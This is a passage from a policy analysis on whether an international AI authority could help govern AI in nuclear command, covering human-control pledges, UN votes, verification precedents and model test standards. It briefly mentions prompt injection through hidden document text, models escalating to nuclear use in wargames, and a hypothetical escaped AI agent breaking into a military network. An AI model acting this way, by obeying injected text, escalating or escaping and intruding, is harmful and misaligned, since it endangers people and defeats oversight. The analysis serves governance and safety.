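Finally, a machine could take part in the launch decision. The nearest known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, the system could pass on the authority to launch. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

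A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use covers only part of the danger, because a president who orders a strike in response to a false warning has still obeyed it.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, in a paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to extend the promise to early warning and advice.

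On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published this wording, and China's account echoed it. It was the first time the two countries had jointly taken this position. The statement was narrower than the 2022 promise because it covered the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind that decision. It was also a political statement, with no treaty or means of checking compliance.

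Presidents Trump and Xi reached a different understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly in the interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters does not quote him on nuclear weapons.

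The Chinese readout is even vaguer, mentioning neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout attributes this remark to Xi alone.

Xi and Trump also met President Putin that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders announced no arms-control commitments and no date for the dialogue, and that China has long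 resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

| Statement | Governments | What humans must do | Names nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Control actions that inform and carry out decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Lima, 2024 | United States, China | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
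| Shenzhen, 2026, in Bessent's account | United States, China | Take part in launching major military operations | No |
| Three-way declaration, 2026 | United States, China, Russia | No rule on AI | Yes |

The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement, but it requires less. A person can be "involved" in a launch by confirming a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, which is hardly control. A nuclear strike would certainly count as a major operation, so Bessent's version covers it by implication. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Still, the two governments are discussing AI more openly than they were. Neither side's readout of their Beijing summit in May 2026 explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to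 CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

### Votes and talks at the United Nations

Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept rules written by other countries. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The resolution urged nuclear-armed states to keep command systems that use AI under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had already made much the same promise twice.

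The following month the Assembly adopted two broader resolutions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). One convened informal talks on military AI and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other, on autonomous weapons, passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both. Britain, France and Pakistan co-sponsored the resolution on military AI. China did not oppose that resolution or abstain on it, but it abstained on the one on autonomous weapons.

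The United States had voted for a similar resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new administration and growing geopolitical tension. These votes suggest that an AI authority would struggle to impose any rule on military AI by majority vote, although a government that dislikes a resolution may still accept its content.

UN Secretary-General Guterres asked all nuclear-armed states in June 2025 to agree that humans, not machines, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Review conferences for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most recently held in New York in spring 2026, could also record such a rule. But they normally adopt conclusions by consensus and have no inspectors, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

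The UN's newest effort is an international forum on military AI, which its Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) planned to open on 22 October 2026. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, warned that the room for human judgement is narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain", according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He gave few details of what the forum would do, but said that all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT had helped to fund the institute's new centre on AI, which will run the forum. The centre is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, but it has no power to inspect anyone.

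Years of talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to define human control. By 2025 most governments in those talks supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". India and Israel, both nuclear-armed, questioned whether it would apply during design, deployment and use alike. The United States argued that control and judgment are useful guidance but not existing legal requirements. Nuclear command would raise the same disagreements, for example over whether a person controls a launch if software chose all the options.

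### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more practical progress on communication. In September 2026 they held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called their first AI dialogue, although their officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later in September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

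Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The plans thus treat AI incidents and military crises separately, although an incident could easily be both. If an AI agent broke into a computer that carried missile-warning data, the victim might see the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

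A communication line helps only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine meetings about minor incidents would probably do more to build that habit than the line would.

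### The Trilateral Initiative

Governments once tried to let international inspectors check some of their most secret nuclear material. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had unwanted plutonium from dismantled warheads, and the IAEA was to confirm that none of it returned to weapons. Its usual safeguards would have revealed too much, because precise measurements of a warhead component can show how to build a warhead. The NPT also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

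The engineers' solution was to measure the material without showing anyone the measurements.

1. The plutonium stays in a closed container, which staff place in a shielded measuring system.
2. Detectors record the neutrons and gamma rays that the plutonium gives off.
3. A computer inside the system compares the results with agreed thresholds. It checks whether plutonium is present, whether its isotopes are typical of weapons, and whether its mass is above a minimum.
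4. Inspectors see only a green or red light for each question.

The shielding and electronics that hold back the detailed data are called an information barrier. If the minimum were two kilograms, a green light would mean the container held at least that much, but inspectors could not tell whether it held two kilograms or four.

Both the host country and the inspectors had to trust the machine. The host wanted to examine every part before use to make sure the machine would not secretly record or transmit data. The inspectors were wary of equipment that the host had built or handled, because it might simply show green every time. They could test it with material of known composition, or choose at random between identical machines and take one apart.

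American laboratories demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in August 2000. Russian engineers at Sarov built another system, which used neutrons and gamma rays, but did not demonstrate it until 2009. Lawyers meanwhile drafted a model inspection agreement, and officials considered storage sites at Mayak in the Urals and Savannah River in South Carolina.

In September 2002 the three parties announced that the work was complete. The technical work had gone fairly well, but neither country ever signed an inspection agreement based on it or submitted secret warhead material. The governments had not settled how much material to include, how long inspections would last or who would pay. The leaders who began the project had also left office, and their successors had less interest in it.

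The Trilateral Initiative is the closest precedent for checking nuclear command, but it was a much easier case. It covered surplus plutonium, so inspections would not have exposed a weapon in service. The IAEA already had staff who measured plutonium, and the US and Russian governments had asked for the project themselves.

### The argument from shared models

The best argument for extending the AI authority to nuclear command is that civilian and military systems may use the same models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. The companies build one general-purpose model at great expense and adapt it for different customers. If the original has a hidden flaw, the military version may have it too.

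The authority would already test the original model. Its staff might find that the model becomes overconfident when several weak signals agree, or that text hidden in a document can change its instructions. A military analyst who used the same model to summarise intelligence would want to know this. If the authority had to ignore military use, it could find a serious danger and be unable to warn the people most exposed to it.

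In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an experiment in which general-purpose language models played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and their decisions had no real consequences. The experiment is a good reason to test newer models in the same way, but it does not show how they would behave in a command centre.

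The argument also has gaps. No government has publicly said that a general-purpose language model helps run its nuclear command. Early-warning systems probably rely mostly on specialised software, which the authority would never have tested. Armed forces may retrain a model, connect it to secret data or add safeguards, which may remove faults in the civilian version and introduce new ones. Shared models are a stronger reason to share test results than to inspect the finished military system.

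### Can inspectors check software?

Plutonium has physical properties that its owner cannot change, but someone can copy software perfectly and replace it in minutes. An inspector might test a safe program on Monday and not know what was running on Tuesday. Inspecting AI is harder still, because even its developers cannot predict a large model's behaviour in every situation.

Cryptography solves part of this problem. Engineers can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file, and the hash changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could compare hashes to confirm, without reading a program, that it was the one they had tested. But a matching hash does not prove that the computer connected to the missiles is running that program, or that no second computer exists. Special hardware could report what it is running, but then both sides would have to trust the hardware, as they had to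 trust the measuring systems in the Trilateral Initiative.

Inspectors might instead check a physical feature, such as an electrical circuit that is completed only when two officers turn their keys. This would be much easier to inspect than a model. Inspectors could confirm that software alone could not launch a missile through that circuit, but not that the officers had reliable information or enough time to question it. The objection about software is therefore strong, especially for early warning and advice, but it does not rule out every useful inspection.

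### Would any state open its command system?

No nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreign inspectors into a command system it still uses. A rival that knew where orders originated, which links carried them and how long they took could plan to cut them off. Even a "pass" or "fail" result could show an attacker how to confuse a warning system, if the system failed a test with a certain kind of false signal. Governments also benefit from uncertainty, because a rival that is unsure whether it can stop retaliation is less likely to attack.

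States have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections before, but those under the New START treaty of 2010 did not cover command systems. The treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No third country took part in the inspections, and an AI authority with staff from many countries would have to offer something that the two governments could not get from each other.

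Voluntary declarations would expose much less. A government could state which functions it forbids AI to perform, what training its officers receive, and how it tests software before use. Other governments could not verify these statements, but officials at home could cite a public rule when a supplier or commander wanted to relax it. Other states could also cite the rule to justify asking questions if they saw evidence of a breach.

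Two governments can cooperate more closely without an international inspectorate, as the United States and Russia did at the end of 1999. They worried that computers might misread the year 2000 and produce false missile warnings, so Russian officers spent the turn of the year at an air base in Colorado, watching missile launch data with American officers. Neither side needed to examine the other's software. In 2000 the two governments agreed to create a permanent centre in Moscow but never opened it. A similar arrangement could let American and Chinese officers compare warnings during a crisis, even if neither side trusted the other's AI.

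### A register of promises that humans decide

The AI authority could keep a public register in which governments record a promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Because the authority's mandate excludes military matters, the simplest lawful route would be a short optional protocol that lets states deposit these declarations. The authority's staff would have no power to assess them, so they would need almost no new expertise.

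The United States and China could plausibly consent, since both accepted the basic rule in 2024. Russia's consent is less certain, and each government would probably want its own wording. An AI authority would fill only a modest gap, because the UN could keep the same register. It might have an advantage over NPT conferences if it included India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty.

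This extension would be credible but mainly symbolic. Its value would depend on the wording of the declarations. A promise that covered early warning and advice, as the American, British and French paper did, would be worth much more than one that covered only the final order. The staff should not rate the declarations, because a government that had agreed to a register might reasonably object to a score.

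### A source of facts during an incident

The AI authority could not credibly run the incident channel for nuclear crises. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up their own channel, and in an emergency they would not want messages to pass through a third party. The authority would also lack expertise in military signals. Other pairs of rivals, including India and Pakistan, have their own arrangements, and an American non-profit is developing a resilient global communications system called CATALINK. A new operator would add delay and meet little unmet need.

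The authority could still help the people on the line. Suppose an AI agent that escaped from an American company entered a Chinese military network, much as agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. China might suspect a deliberate attack and would give little weight to an American denial. If the authority had tested the agent's model, its staff might recognise the agent's behaviour and help confirm where it came from.

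The authority could supply facts about an incident within its civilian mandate if it examined only the model and the company's records. Both governments would have to agree in advance on what it could share and how quickly. It should not promise too much, because an army could disguise an attack as an accident involving a civilian model. The task is still credible, and the authority could start with incidents that have no military connection.

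### Test standards for AI products that militaries buy

Setting test standards is the most promising of the four roles. The AI authority would already set safety standards for civilian models, and a defence ministry could choose to require its suppliers to meet them, just as armed forces buy ordinary computers built to civilian standards. The authority would need no access to military systems and no change to its mandate.

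A useful standard would test for the faults that matter most in urgent decisions. Testers could check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, whether false information in one source misleads it, and whether it recommends more escalation when told that time is short. The authority would need some outside specialists in crisis decisions, but much of this work resembles other model testing. The authority could publish its methods but give detailed results only to developers and their governments, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

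The authority could not claim the task of writing standards specifically for nuclear command just because nuclear war might involve AI. The principle of speciality, which the International Court of Justice applied when it declined to answer the WHO's question about nuclear weapons, would rule that out. The authority would need an amendment or protocol, and the nuclear-armed states would have to want one. A general standard that is useful in many settings avoids this difficulty.

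UNIDIR's planned guidelines for industry would compete with the authority's work, but the two could work together quite easily. The guidelines will be voluntary rules on responsible behaviour, while the authority could offer repeatable tests from people with access to the models. American officials might dislike a foreign standard, though the Pentagon could ignore it if it were voluntary.

The main danger is false confidence, because a model that passes the tests in its civilian form may fail after an army retrains it or connects it to other software. The certificate should therefore name the exact version tested and state that it does not cover use in nuclear command. With that limit, setting test standards would be a credible extension of the authority's mandate, and a very small one for the civilian versions of models.

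### Inspecting command systems

Inspecting nuclear command would fail three of the four tests. The members would have to remove the military exclusion, and the authority could not use implied powers to get round it. Its staff would not know enough about missile warning or secure military networks, and few people who did would be free to join an international organisation. The governments concerned would almost certainly refuse consent. Inspection would pass the fourth test, that there is a gap to fill, because nobody checks whether states keep their promises about human control.

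Two nuclear powers might someday agree to show each other a physical safeguard, such as a launch circuit that needs human action. They might ask the AI authority to help design a test of it, as the United States and Russia asked the IAEA for help with plutonium. The request would have to come from the two powers, because if the authority's staff or a majority of its members demanded access, the United States could respond by closing its civilian data centres to inspectors as well.
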